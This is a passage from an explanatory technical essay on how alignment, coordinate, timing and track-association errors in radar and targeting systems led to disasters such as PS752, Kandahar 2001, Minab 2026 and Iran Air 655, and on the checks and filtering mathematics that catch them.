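| Course of the airliner | 309° | 054° | 056° | 052° in the 2020 text, 056° in 2021 |

The published directions fit an error of 107°, but the final report gives 105°. Binnie, in *Misaligned Iranian air defence system shot down Ukrainian airliner*, noticed that the map in the 2020 report showed 56° where the text had 52°. These discrepancies are too small to matter to the crew's mistake, because with either error an airliner coming from the airport in the southeast would have appeared to approach from the southwest, the direction of Iraq.

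#### The missing message and the shot

At 06:14:19 the operator announced the target to his coordination centre over the network. According to the AAIB, the message did not get through, and the centre's recordings do not contain it. He fired the first missile 20 seconds after the announcement, and its fuse activated at 06:14:57. The radar kept tracking the aircraft, and the crew fired a second missile at 06:15:09.

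The operator had no permission to fire. Under the procedures that the Civil Aviation Organization describes, an operator who cannot reach the centre and has received no order must not fire. The organisation lists four events that together led to the loss of the airliner: the incorrect north setting, the lost message, the mistaken identification and the unauthorised shot. By its account, the airliner would have survived if any one of them had not happened.

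The lost message may have mattered most. Air defence coordinators had cleared the flight to depart about 20 minutes before the shot, under a rule introduced that night to prevent this kind of mistake. As Binnie points out, the centre might have recognised the alignment error if it had heard the operator's report.

#### What supports Iran's account, and what does not

Iran's investigators observed a re-enactment in which the military placed two units where the original had stood, one with the same alignment error and one without. A Boeing 737 flew a similar route twice. The crew of the correctly aligned unit saw the aircraft coming from the airport, while the crew of the misaligned unit saw it approaching from the west. The test confirms that this kind of error makes an aircraft appear to come from the wrong direction, but it can't show that the original unit had the error or when the error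 began.

The recorded missile positions are slightly more informative. The first missile's last recorded position was about 400 metres south of the airliner's track, even though that missile damaged the aircraft. The AAIB attributed this gap mainly to the system's north being set wrongly, and shifted the data to fit. If the airliner was 10 to 12 km away, 400 metres corresponds to an angle of about two degrees, which is also the difference between Iran's two figures. But the launch data came from the military, so the match is not independent proof.

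Canada, which had many citizens and residents on board, had its own Forensic Team examine the downing. The team checked its findings against classified information for the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021). Its experts thought an operator could introduce a 105° error in the system's direction, but they doubted Iran's account of how the error happened.

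A Tor-M1 that arrives on a trailer has normally been without power, so its crew must align the navigation system at start-up. According to the Forensic Team's *Operator Action #1*, the vehicle would probably have driven itself for a move of 100 metres, and such systems do not usually need realignment after such a move. The team also found it hard to believe that a unit on high alert would spend more than an hour on standby.

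An error made when the unit first arrived, around midnight, would be more consistent with how the equipment works than one made during a short drive, but the Forensic Team could not confirm this either. An error that early would also make the failure to notice it worse, because the team counted nine departures from the airport that day before PS752.

Four of these flights left after the move that Iran describes. FlightGlobal lists two by Qatar Airways, one by Turkish Airlines and one by AtlasGlobal, all between 05:00 and 05:39. Their safe departure fits Iran's account if the unit's radar was off during standby. If the radar was on, these flights should also have appeared to come from the wrong direction, and the operator would probably have asked his commanders about them. The Forensic Team's *Command and Control Failures* concludes that commanders very likely missed several chances to correct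 him. PS752 was due to leave at 05:15 but was delayed because the airline had to remove about two tonnes of baggage to reduce the weight. If it had left on time, it would have passed the unit during standby, according to Iran's timetable.

The communications failure is also unexplained. The Forensic Team found no evidence of jamming and thought an overloaded network was more likely, but an overload should have affected other units too.

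Even so, the team found nothing to contradict the claim that the operator mistook the airliner for a threat, and no evidence that anyone ordered the attack in advance. It thought it likely that the unit had not been aligned correctly, or that the wrong alignment had gone unnoticed. A misaligned radar is therefore the best available explanation for the wrong direction. The cause of the misalignment, the standby period and what happened to the message remain unproved. The unit's recordings from that morning could settle much of this, but Canada said in 2021 that Iran had not responded to its requests.

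### Coordinates that people enter

At Tehran, north was wrong by a large angle, but a single wrong set of coordinates can do as much damage even when every direction is right. In the best-known example, which comes from an attack rather than air defence, an American B-52 dropped a 2,000-pound satellite-guided bomb on American soldiers and their Afghan allies near Kandahar, Afghanistan, on 5 December 2001.

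*'Friendly Fire' Deaths Traced to Dead Battery* (Loeb, 2002) reports that an air controller on the ground used a GPS receiver to calculate the position of a Taliban outpost. He gave the position to one aircraft in degrees, minutes and seconds. He then recalculated it in decimal degrees, which the B-52 needed, but the receiver's battery died. After he replaced the battery, the receiver showed its own position, as its makers had programmed it to do, and he read those coordinates to the B-52.

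The bomb killed three American soldiers. Early official counts put Afghan deaths at five or six, but local commanders told the Los Angeles Times that about 25 had died (*The U.S. Bomb That Nearly Killed Karzai*). Hamid Karzai, who became Afghanistan's interim leader that day, suffered cuts from flying glass.

Both newspapers relied on unnamed defence officials, and the military investigation was still under way when they published. The battery story is well reported, but these accounts do not officially confirm it. Loeb's source called the error an understandable mistake under stress and a training problem. Training would help, but even a trained user will eventually miss the change if a receiver replaces a target's position with the user's own without warning.

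Converting coordinates from degrees and minutes to decimal degrees can itself introduce errors. If someone enters 31 degrees 30 minutes as 31.30 degrees instead of 31.50, the recorded position is wrong by 0.2 degrees of latitude, or about 22 km.

### Locations that go out of date

Coordinates can also be exact while the description attached to them is years old. This appears to have happened on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, when a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. According to the UN and Iranian officials cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), the strike killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them under 12.

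The building had once stood inside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards but was walled off from it between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency's target data still labelled the building as military, according to preliminary findings reported by The New York Times (2026). Investigators did not yet fully understand how the old data had reached the headquarters running the war.

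An intelligence analyst recorded the change in 2019, but in a tool that had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The database also contained warnings that some of its information was old. According to a copy of CNN's report in Egypt Independent, sources said that senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets.

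The role of software is disputed. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* attributes the error to people, and describes a review that should take place 24 to 48 hours before such a strike. A Chinese summary of American reporting, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), adds that some headquarters staff had expected Maven, a battlefield intelligence system, to flag outdated entries. Its maker, Palantir, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it. The two accounts are compatible, because people supplied and approved the old data, and some of them assumed that a program would catch it.

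These details come largely from unnamed officials. The Pentagon was withholding its own report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

The people who planned these attacks had more time than a crew facing a missile. But air defence computers also store locations that can go out of date: friendly units, airports, civil air routes, no-fire areas and the battery's own surveyed position.

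### Interference with satellite navigation

Interference with satellite signals can also cause position errors, even when nobody has mistyped a position or left it in a database for too long. Jamming drowns out the signals with noise, so the receiver usually stops giving a position. Spoofing supplies false signals, so the receiver may show a false position that looks normal. A missing position is safer than a false one because the crew can see that it is missing.

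The cockpit recording from PS752 contains two such warnings. The captain reported the right GPS receiver as "invalid" at 06:14:43 and the left one at 06:14:50, six seconds before the sound of the explosion. The cause is not clear from the transcript. The airliner was following its normal route, so the loss of GPS does not explain why the unit fired.

Interference with satellite signals need not be serious for a parked battery, because the computer can keep the surveyed position and treat any sudden change in the receiver's reading as a fault. A moving vehicle or ship must rely on inertial navigation instead. Common aircraft-grade equipment drifts by about one nautical mile an hour, or half a metre a second, so its error exceeds an allowance of 50 metres in less than two minutes. Better equipment takes longer to drift that far. Interference may also remove the time signal, and a vehicle that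 finds north with two satellite antennas loses that source of direction as well.

Much of the recent work on operating without satellites, such as the Royal Navy's 2026 radar trial, concerns time, but a moving ship can't determine its position from an accurate clock alone. The missing requirements that the Belfer Center found in American programmes for uncrewed vehicles are therefore at least as serious for position as for time.

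### Checks that catch these errors

After every move, the crew should compare the radar's picture with something whose position they know. A surveyed mast works well because it doesn't move. An airliner that broadcasts its position is a rougher reference, but one often passes without anyone arranging it. If Iran's account is right, a single airliner climbing away from Imam Khomeini airport would have been enough to reveal the error, because it would have appeared 105° away from the airport's true direction.

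Small errors are much harder to detect by comparing radar measurements with aircraft positions. If an airliner flying at 250 metres a second broadcasts its position one second late, the broadcast position will be 250 metres off. At a distance of 50 km, this can look like an alignment error of 0.3°. Compton describes an attempt to detect the sun's effect on a radar by comparing its height measurements with those of passing aircraft. The differences scattered by roughly 500 to 1,700 feet and showed no pattern, while a tilt of one mil accounts for at most about 600 feet at 100 nautical miles. A crew that needs accuracy of a tenth of a degree should use a fixed reference, or average many aircraft under similar conditions. If the tilt varies during the day, a permanent level sensor that corrects the measurements is better than occasional checks, and Compton notes that some European radars already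 had one.

A second source of heading is useful even if it is crude. A magnetic compass that is wrong by five degrees can reveal an error of 105°, though it can't confirm an alignment to a tenth of a degree. As with clocks, the two sources must be independent, so the crew must not type the same value for north into both. Comparing the radar with others that observe the same objects can also reveal a heading error.

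Plausibility limits need no extra equipment. If the inertial system recorded that the vehicle turned 10° during a move, a new setting that implies a 115° turn should raise an alarm. In the Afghan case, a program could have refused any target position so close to the caller's own that the bomb could hit him.

Read-back, in which the listener repeats the numbers, catches errors in hearing and typing. Near Kandahar, it would not have helped if the bomber's crew had repeated only the coordinates, because the controller would have heard the same numbers that he saw on his screen. A useful read-back includes something the controller knows separately, such as the distance and direction from his position to the target. In this case the crew would have read back a distance of zero metres, and he would probably have noticed the error.

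Devices should also not fill in default values without telling the user. After a restart, a target field should be empty, or the screen should clearly label the position as the user's own. An air defence unit that has moved or lost power should mark its north as unconfirmed until someone checks it. Designers can also add an interlock that blocks automatic firing until then. That could leave people undefended if an attack arrives during the check, so one compromise is to let the crew fire only at objects that another, correctly aligned unit has identified.

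Stored locations need **expiry dates**, and the right period depends on how fast the object can move:

longest useful age = permitted position error / greatest likely speed

If a friendly ship can travel at 15 metres a second and the permitted error is 500 metres, its recorded position is reliable for only 33 seconds. A building doesn't move, but its use can change, so its record needs checking at fixed intervals and again before anyone relies on it to fire. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence at Minab as a failure to take all feasible precautions. If commanders did bypass the database's warnings, a date on the record was not enough to prevent this. An expired target should come off the list until a named person verifies it again.

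The system should keep its records of anything it is supposed to protect, even when they are out of date. If a friendly ship's position expires and the system deletes it, the next radar echo from that ship may look like an unknown object. The system should instead mark the old position as uncertain and enlarge the area in which the ship might be. A protected site such as a school or hospital should stay protected until someone confirms that it has gone.

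## Combining reports from several sensors

A second sensor can cover an area that a hill hides from the first, confirm a weak echo, or keep a track going when the first loses it. But two sensors rarely report the same aircraft at exactly the same position. The computer that combines their reports has to work out whether a difference comes from an error or a second aircraft.

Some differences between sensors' reports are random and change with every measurement, while others, which engineers call registration errors, stay the same. *Radar networks* (2020), a review of the field, lists unsynchronised clocks, uncertain radar positions and directions, and constant measurement errors among the causes of registration errors.

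### One aircraft or two

Suppose radar A tracks an aircraft flying east at 250 metres a second and places it at a certain point at 12:00:00. Radar B then reports an aircraft 300 metres from that point, with a time tag of 12:00:01. Because A's aircraft has moved during that second, the computer first predicts its position at 12:00:01, 250 metres further east, and then measures the distance from there to B's report.

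| Position of B's report relative to A's | Distance from the prediction |
|---|---|
| 300 metres east (ahead) | 50 metres |
| 300 metres north (to the side) | 390 metres |
| 300 metres west (behind) | 550 metres |

How far is too far depends on the accuracy of the sensors. The standard association test therefore divides the squared distance by the variance that the computer expects:

*d*² = (distance between report and prediction)² / expected variance

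The expected variance is the variance of the new measurement plus that of the prediction. Macdonald and Hopgood use the same sum in *Joint Spatio-Temporal Bias Estimation and Tracking for GNSS-Denied Sensor Networks* to score how well a report fits a track. If B's measurements have a standard deviation (a typical error) of 80 metres in each direction and the prediction has one of 60 metres, the expected variance in each direction is 80² + 60² = 10,000 square metres. For random, bell-shaped errors in two dimensions, the *d*² of a report of the right aircraft exceeds *g* with probability e^(−*g*/2), so a limit of 9.21 accepts 99 per cent of correct reports.

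- Accepted, 50 metres from the prediction: 50² / 10,000 = 0.25
- Rejected, 390 metres from the prediction: 390² / 10,000 = 15.2

The computer merges the first report with A's track and treats the second as a new object. If more reports follow in the same place, the screen shows two aircraft. There may really be two, but if radar B's whole picture is shifted, the second is a duplicate of the first. The duplicate looks convincing because it flies at a realistic speed on a realistic course. The test allows only for random error, which would put a correct report that far out about once in 2,000 times, so the computer treats a constant offset as another aircraft.

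If the computer ignores the time tags, it makes a different error. All three reports are then 300 metres from A's position, *d*² is 9.0, and the computer accepts them all, including any that came from a different aircraft.

Widening the limit to tolerate poor registration would make the system merge aircraft that really are flying close together. It is better to treat each direction separately, because many radars measure distance more accurately than bearing. With a standard deviation of 50 metres in distance and 150 metres sideways, a 300-metre difference gives a *d*² of 36 if it is in distance and 4 if it is sideways.

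#### How two aircraft swap identities

A constant offset can also cause an otherwise correct report to be attached to the wrong track. Suppose a friendly aircraft and an unidentified one fly 400 metres apart, and B's picture is shifted 300 metres in the direction of the unidentified aircraft. B's report of the friendly aircraft then lies 300 metres from that aircraft's track (*d*² = 9) but only 100 metres from the unidentified one's (*d*² = 1). A program that assigns each report to the nearest track will assign this one, with any IFF reply attached to it, to the unidentified aircraft.

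Comparing complete pairings prevents this swap. B's report of the unidentified aircraft lies 300 metres from that aircraft's track and 700 metres from the friend's. The correct pairing scores 9 + 9 = 18 and the swapped one 1 + 49 = 50, so the program chooses the correct one. This works only if B detects both aircraft. If B reports the friend alone, the wrong track still has the better score.

### Reports that arrive late or out of order

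A report may pass through several computers and a radio network before it reaches the tracker, so an earlier measurement can arrive after a later one. Engineers call a measurement out of sequence if it is older than the tracker's current estimate. If the tracker treats a four-second-old report as current, it places an aircraft flying at 250 metres a second one kilometre behind its track. With the variance used above, *d*² is 100, and the tracker may start a false track behind the real aircraft.

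If the sensor recorded the time of the measurement, the program can put a late report in its proper place. *Target Tracking via LiDAR-RADAR Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Racing* (2025), which deals with driverless racing cars, describes a method in four steps:

1. The program stores its recent estimates together with the measurements that produced them.
2. When a late report arrives, it goes back to the last estimate made before the report's time tag.
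3. It inserts the report in the right order.
4. It recalculates everything from there to the present.

A system tracking a missile may not have time to recalculate. The software in *Robust and Precise Vehicle Localization based on Multi-sensor Fusion* (2017) runs two filters (programs that update an estimate with each measurement). One gives the vehicle's current position immediately, while the other processes the delayed measurements.

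The program can also use a late report without replaying the whole history. It estimates where the object was when the sensor made the measurement, a step called retrodiction, and uses the difference between that estimate and the measurement to correct the present estimate. In simulations reported in *Continuous-discrete multiple target tracking with out-of-sequence measurements* (2021), optimal processing of late reports reduced the tracking error.

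### Registration by comparing common tracks

Registration means measuring the constant differences between sensors and subtracting them. Each comparison also contains random error, so one is not enough. If the measured difference between two radars varies randomly by about 100 metres, averaging 100 independent comparisons reduces the uncertainty to about 10 metres.

The average still mixes position with time. For aircraft flying along the line of the offset:

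difference = position offset + velocity × time offset

Suppose that, after allowing for the time tags, radar B places an eastbound aircraft 300 metres further east than radar A does. B's picture may be shifted by 300 metres. It may also be shifted by only 50 metres, with a clock one second slow, or not shifted at all, with a clock 1.2 seconds slow. More reports of the same aircraft on the same course can't settle the question. A westbound aircraft at the same speed can. If B places that one 200 metres further west than A does, the two equations are:

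- eastbound: 300 = position offset + 250 × time offset
- westbound: −200 = position offset − 250 × time offset

Averaging the position differences for the two aircraft gives a position offset of 50 metres, and subtracting one difference from the other gives a time offset of one second. If the program had corrected only the position offset, the clock error would have left both aircraft wrong by 250 metres, in opposite directions. To find an angle error as well, the program needs aircraft at different distances.

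Comparing speed records is another way to find the time offset, since a constant shift in position doesn't change an object's speed. *Spatiotemporal Calibration and Ground Truth Estimation for High-Precision SLAM Benchmarking* (2025), written for virtual and augmented reality equipment, slides one velocity record along another until they match best, then refines the result together with the other unknowns. The method needs an object that speeds up, slows down or turns, because at a constant velocity every part of the record looks the same.

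#### Estimating time and position together

Yang, Bar-Shalom and Huang (2026), in *Camera Calibration Using Inaccurate and Asynchronous Discrete GPS Trajectory from Drones*, consider it more robust to estimate time and position errors together than one after the other. They calibrate a fixed camera by flying a drone carrying a GPS receiver in front of it. Their program solves for five unknowns at once: the camera's three angles, the error in the GPS altitude and the time offset between camera and receiver. In simulations with a suitable flight path, the remaining calibration error was 14 per cent of the camera's ordinary measurement error. The result depends strongly on the path, so they prefer a dedicated calibration flight to relying on passing objects.

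A defence unit that has just arrived may have no time for a special flight. Macdonald and Hopgood therefore estimate the offsets while tracking. In their simulation, two radars at the same place watched one object for 2,000 seconds, and one radar's reports were half a second late and turned by 10°. The program ran many trackers side by side, each assuming a different combination of delay and angle, and gave more weight to those whose predictions fitted the next reports. They compared the results with those of two perfectly registered radars:

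| Arrangement | Extra position error |
|---|---|
| Two radars, offsets corrected | about 0.4 metres |
| One radar alone | about 1.6 metres |
| Two radars, offsets not corrected | about 5,500 metres |

Adding an unregistered second radar was therefore far worse than not adding one. The last figure reflects an unusually large angle error, though, and the test was easy in other ways, because there was no clutter, the radars never missed the object, and the true delay was exactly one of the values that the program tried. The method also needs much more computation as the number of unknowns grows. Twenty possible delays and twenty possible angles require 400 trackers, and a third unknown with twenty values would require 8,000.

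Newer methods relax some of these conditions. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Average Fusion and Spatiotemporal Registration*, spread the work across a network of sensors, but their version for unknown time offsets assumes that the target moves at nearly constant velocity. *Sequential Spatiotemporal Bias Compensation and Data Fusion* covers targets that turn or accelerate. *Improved Gaussian mean shift radar dynamic bias registration* (2025) handles errors that change unpredictably over time, which would suit a radar on a tower that bends in the sun. Most of the evidence in this field comes from simulations. *Multi-Observer Vehicle Localization Case Study with Roadside Radar and Connected Vehicle Sensing* (2026) tested a real roadside radar and needed five calibration runs to estimate its position transform and clock offset.

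Even with a good method, the program must match tracks of the same target before it can measure the offset between them. According to *Robust Joint Association and Registration Under Large Sensor Bias*, a large offset makes closely spaced targets hard to match, and wrong matches then make the estimate of the offset worse. It is safer to start with isolated aircraft, which leave little doubt about the match.

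Comparing sensors reveals only how they differ. *Comprehensive Time-Offset Estimation for Multisensor Target Tracking* (2019) proves this for time offsets. If two radars' clocks are both one second slow, their tracks will agree but both will be wrong, so registration does not replace checks against an outside reference.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The Airbus A300 had left Bandar Abbas for Dubai 27 minutes late, while the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats. Military aircraft also used the airport. The ship's Aegis system tracked the airliner accurately from take-off, but the crew linked the airliner to information that belonged to something else.

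Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the team that reconstructed the seven minutes of the flight from the ship's data tapes for the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

#### An IFF reply from the wrong place

IFF equipment uses several types of query, called modes. Military aircraft reply to Mode II, and both civil and military aircraft reply to Mode III. Flight 655 replied in Mode III with the code 6760 throughout. But the officer's assistant responsible for identification saw a Mode II reply with the code 1100, which the ship's crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and announced an F-14.

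The operator selected the airliner's track as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on his screen moved with the aircraft, but the area from which his separate IFF unit accepted replies stayed near the airport. At 300 knots, an aircraft travels about 14 km in 90 seconds. The weather that day carried radio signals unusually far, so a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the reply. Fogarty's team considered this the likely explanation, although nobody identified the aircraft.

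The operator, not the ship's main computer, linked a Mode II reply to the airliner. He used equipment that did not warn him that the airliner had left the area he was interrogating.

#### A track number with a new owner

Vincennes first gave the airliner track number 4474. The frigate USS Sides reported the same aircraft over the data link as 4131. Aegis correctly merged the two tracks and kept the number 4131.

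The ship's captain, Will Rogers, later told Dotterway what he thought had happened next, and Dotterway reported it in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (1992), a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School. The change of number triggered no alert, and 4474 became available again. Another American ship gave it to an A-6, a US Navy attack aircraft that was descending far to the southeast. When the airliner was about 20 nautical miles away, Rogers asked what 4474 was doing. An operator typed in the number instead of selecting the airliner's symbol on the screen, and read out the A-6's descent.

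Rogers's account concerns the reuse of track number 4474. Fogarty's report states that no confusion of track numbers occurred on the data link, but that finding concerns two objects sharing the number 4131. The report also records that an operator called up track 4474 for five seconds at about the time Rogers describes. That track was 110 nautical miles away, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots, so it could not have been the airliner.

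The reassignment is therefore well supported. Cox (2018), the director of the Navy's history office, accepts it in *The Fog of War*. It is less certain that the wrong reading reached the captain and influenced him, because the tapes show which track the operator selected but not what he then said.

#### The recorded climb

| | What the equipment recorded | What members of the crew reported or recalled |
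|---|---|---|
| IFF | Mode III only, code 6760 | Mode II, code 1100, an F-14 |
| Height | Steady climb to 13,500 feet | Descent, with 7,800 feet the most common figure |
| Speed near the ship | 371 to 385 knots | About 445 to 450 knots |

The ship's radar and the height sent by the airliner's transponder both showed the climb. When the airliner was 15 nautical miles from the ship, the system recorded its height as 11,000 feet, but an operator later recalled 7,700 feet. The crew fired when the airliner was about 10 nautical miles away and its recorded height was nearly 13,000 feet.

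The Department of Defense report gives several possible explanations for the reported descent. The operator who kept calling out figures may have confused distance with height, or stress may have led him to fit the data to the attack he expected. Some witnesses may have remembered a later reading, since the figure of 7,800 feet matches the height of the falling airliner 33 seconds after the missile hit. The track-number mix-up accounts better for the reported speed, since 448 knots is close to what the crew reported and the airliner never flew that fast. Several of these errors could have occurred together.

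Senior officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued in the Department of Defense report that the false Mode II reading was not critical, because an attacker could send a civilian code or none. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Fogarty wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data.

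Fogarty also concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. This is fair as a finding about faults, but the design allowed an IFF search area to stay in place while its target moved, and allowed a track number to be reassigned to a different aircraft without alerting anyone.

### Controls on combined tracks

Fogarty recommended finding a way to make the IFF search area follow the selected track automatically. The equipment should also apply the association test to IFF replies. If a reply's position is uncertain by a kilometre, a reply from 14 km away from the airliner has a *d*² of 196. The display should never attribute that reply to the airliner, but can still show it at the place it came from.

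A track number should refer to the same object for the whole engagement. If two tracks merge, the system should retire the unused number and redirect anyone who types it, with a message such as "4474 is now 4131". But a system that retires numbers can run out of them. Vincennes had a block of fewer than 200, and Aegis reused numbers freed by merges so that it could handle more objects than the block allowed. Longer numbers solve this problem. Until a system has them, it can reuse the numbers that have been idle longest and show a warning with each one.

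A **quality figure** beside each track should give the track's likely position error, the age of its last measurement and the sensors that contributed. The tracker already calculates the likely error for the association test, but it leaves out registration errors, so a radar whose positions are badly shifted can still produce a track with an excellent score. Vincennes' consoles showed tracking quality for a selected track, and the airliner's track was good. The crew had no similar figure for the identity, which would have shown that it rested on a single reply that the main computer had never matched to the aircraft.

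**Alarms on disagreement** between sensors can detect registration errors before duplicates appear. If the sensors are well registered and the expected variance is correct, *d*² averages 2 in two dimensions. Over 100 independent common reports, the average should fall between about 1.6 and 2.4 in 95 per cent of cases. With the variance used above, a constant offset of 150 metres raises the average to 4.25, even though most individual reports still pass the test.

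The same principle applies to identity and height. An alarm could have alerted the crew of Vincennes that the label "F-14" conflicted with the IFF data in the computer. The crew of Sides had also judged the aircraft to be civilian, but according to Cox, the ship's captain assumed that Vincennes had a better picture and did not pass on his assessment. A data link that compares the identities assigned by different ships could reveal such a disagreement without relying on a captain to report it. For height, Crowe suggested showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen, which did not display altitude. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci said the Navy would modify its displays of critical information, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

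Late data needs an age limit, which designers can base on how sharply the object can manoeuvre. If an aircraft accelerates at *a* after the last measurement, a prediction that assumes constant velocity is wrong by ½*at*² after *t* seconds. At 10 metres per second squared, that is 20 metres after two seconds and 500 metres after ten. If the permitted error is 100 metres, the limit is √(2 × 100 / 10), or about 4.5 seconds. An older report should not move the live track, but it may still help establish where the aircraft came from. The system should also alert the crew when it rejects reports, because they may otherwise believe two sensors agree on a target when only one is contributing.

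## Predicting where and when to intercept

Sensors measure where a missile was a moment ago. To decide where an interceptor should meet it, the computer also needs a motion model, a set of assumptions about how the object will move. The simplest model assumes a constant velocity:

predicted position = present position + velocity × time

An aircraft 10,000 metres along its course and flying at 250 metres a second will be at 10,250 metres one second later if it doesn't turn or change speed. Models for ballistic missiles add gravity and air resistance, and models for aircraft may include turns.

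### How a filter corrects the prediction

The next measurement will rarely match the prediction exactly, and either could be wrong. The tracker's filter sets how far the estimate moves towards the measurement. The Kalman filter, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, gives more weight to whichever is likely to be more accurate:

new estimate = prediction + *K* × (measurement − prediction)

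*K* = prediction variance / (prediction variance + measurement variance)

*K*, the gain, lies between 0 and 1. With a poor radar it is close to 0, and the filter mostly keeps its prediction. Suppose that the typical error for the aircraft above is 50 metres in position and 30 metres a second in velocity. One step then goes as follows:

1. The filter predicts a position of 10,250 metres.
2. It calculates the variance of this prediction: 50² from the position, (30 × 1)² from the velocity and an allowance of 200 for movements that the model leaves out. The total is 3,600, which means a typical error of 60 metres.
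3. The radar measures 10,300 metres with a typical error of 80 metres, so *K* = 3,600 / (3,600 + 6,400) = 0.36.
4. The new estimate is 10,250 + 0.36 × 50 = 10,268 metres, and its typical error falls to 48 metres.
5. The aircraft is probably also faster than the filter assumed, so the filter raises the velocity by 4.5 metres a second (the velocity's share of the variance, 900, divided by 10,000 and multiplied by the gap of 50 metres).

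The designer guesses the size of the allowance in step 2. Without it, the calculated variance shrinks with every measurement until *K* is almost zero. If the aircraft then turns, the filter hardly reacts and keeps predicting a straight course. If the allowance is too large, the filter follows the radar's random errors, and the predicted course swings about.

### How errors grow with prediction time

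A velocity error of 10 metres a second becomes a position error of 50 metres after 5 seconds. The position error grows faster if the model omits an acceleration, because it then follows the same ½*at*² rule as the error from late reports. An omitted acceleration of 30 metres per second squared causes an error of 60 metres after 2 seconds.

| Seconds ahead | Error from a velocity wrong by 10 m/s | Error from an unmodelled acceleration of 30 m/s² |
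|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 metres | 15 metres |
| 2 | 20 metres | 60 metres |
| 5 | 50 metres | 375 metres |
| 10 | 100 metres | 1,500 metres |

Halving the prediction time halves the position error caused by a wrong velocity estimate and quarters the error caused by unpredicted acceleration. A clock error like the one at Dhahran adds to these errors.

Predicting where a falling missile will be requires a model that includes air resistance. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) gives the speed of Iraq's Scuds as about 2,000 metres a second at a height of 10 to 12 km, but only about half that at 3 km. If such a missile fell straight down from 11 km and slowed at a constant rate, a constant-speed prediction made at the start would be wrong by about 2.7 km by the time the missile reached 3 km.

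### Scuds that broke up and spiralled

The Al Hussein missile that Iraq fired in 1991 was a Soviet Scud B with a smaller warhead and longer fuel tanks. These changes doubled the range, but the missile came down faster and was less stable, and it typically broke apart on the way down. The warhead then fell ahead of a stream of debris. Some missiles also spiralled. *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War* (Lewis and Postol, 1993) describes one over Riyadh that made about one turn a second.

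Both behaviours violate the assumptions of a simple motion model. A filter designed for a smooth path either averages out the spiral or reacts to each turn too late. When a missile breaks up, its pieces slow at different rates, and the computer has to follow the right one. Sullivan's group of physicists, appointed by the American Physical Society, estimated that a warhead falls from 11 km in about 10 seconds, while a tank or a piece of the body takes 25 to 50 seconds. A track that stays with a tank will soon be kilometres behind the warhead.

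The interceptor had little room for such errors because it had to explode within a few metres of the Scud. The two missiles approached each other at 3 km a second or more, which is at least 3 metres every millisecond.

### The dispute over Patriot's success rate

During the war, American officials described Patriot's record as nearly perfect. The Army then lowered its estimate of the success rate twice, and outsiders estimated much lower rates.

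| Assessment | Result |
|---|---|
| US Army, March 1991 | 96 per cent success |
| US Army, May 1991 | 69 per cent success |
| US Army, April 1992 | 59 per cent success |
| GAO, September 1992 | Strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in about 9 per cent of engagements |
| Lewis and Postol, 1993 and later | No confirmed destruction of a warhead in 29 engagements |

The Army's last figure means 26 successes in about 44 engagements. By the Army's account, Patriot destroyed the warhead in 22 of these and pushed it off course or weakened its explosion in the other four. Almost no radar data had been recorded, so the Army's scorers relied on crews' reports, occasional printouts and inspections of craters. In Saudi Arabia, one engineer examined about a third of the engagements, days or weeks later, often after the craters had been filled in. The scorers also took a lack of ground damage as evidence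 of success, so a warhead that fell unnoticed in the desert could count as a success.

Patriot's own records could not confirm kills either. Sullivan and colleagues quote the programme's chief engineer as saying that the system would still record a kill if an interceptor exploded at up to six times the required distance from its target.

GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) examined how well the data supported the Army's most confident claims. It found strong evidence for 9 per cent of engagements, such as a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments or fragment holes in it, or radar data showing that the Scud had slowed sharply amid debris. For another 16 per cent, the evidence was weaker, such as data showing that the interceptor had come close. The 9 per cent includes only engagements that the Army could document well, so the true success rate may have been higher. Steven Hildreth, an analyst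 at the Congressional Research Service, was more critical of the Army's 1991 data, which he thought supported only one destroyed warhead (Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold*).

#### What the news videos could show

Lewis and Postol, both at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used television crews' recordings, which had 30 pictures a second. A Scud moved about 70 metres between pictures. When a Patriot warhead exploded, the air stopped its fireball almost at once, which left a fixed point in a shaky picture. Lewis and Postol measured the distance from the fireball to the Scud and divided it by the distance the Scud moved between pictures. If the result was three or more, they counted a clear miss.

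In one engagement over Riyadh on 26 January 1991, the first interceptor exploded roughly 630 metres behind the Scud, if it was on the Scud's path. The second interceptor's fireball covered the Scud on the screen, but the fireballs looked far larger than the area in which the fragments could do damage, so this did not prove a hit. The warhead emerged, kept falling and exploded on the ground 11 seconds later.

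The Army and Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, said such videos could not be used to score engagements. Experts interviewed for GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) agreed, pointing out that test ranges film at 120 to 250 frames a second, that one camera cannot measure depth and that broadcasters may have spliced the tapes. GAO reported these opinions but did not conduct its own technical review of the videos.

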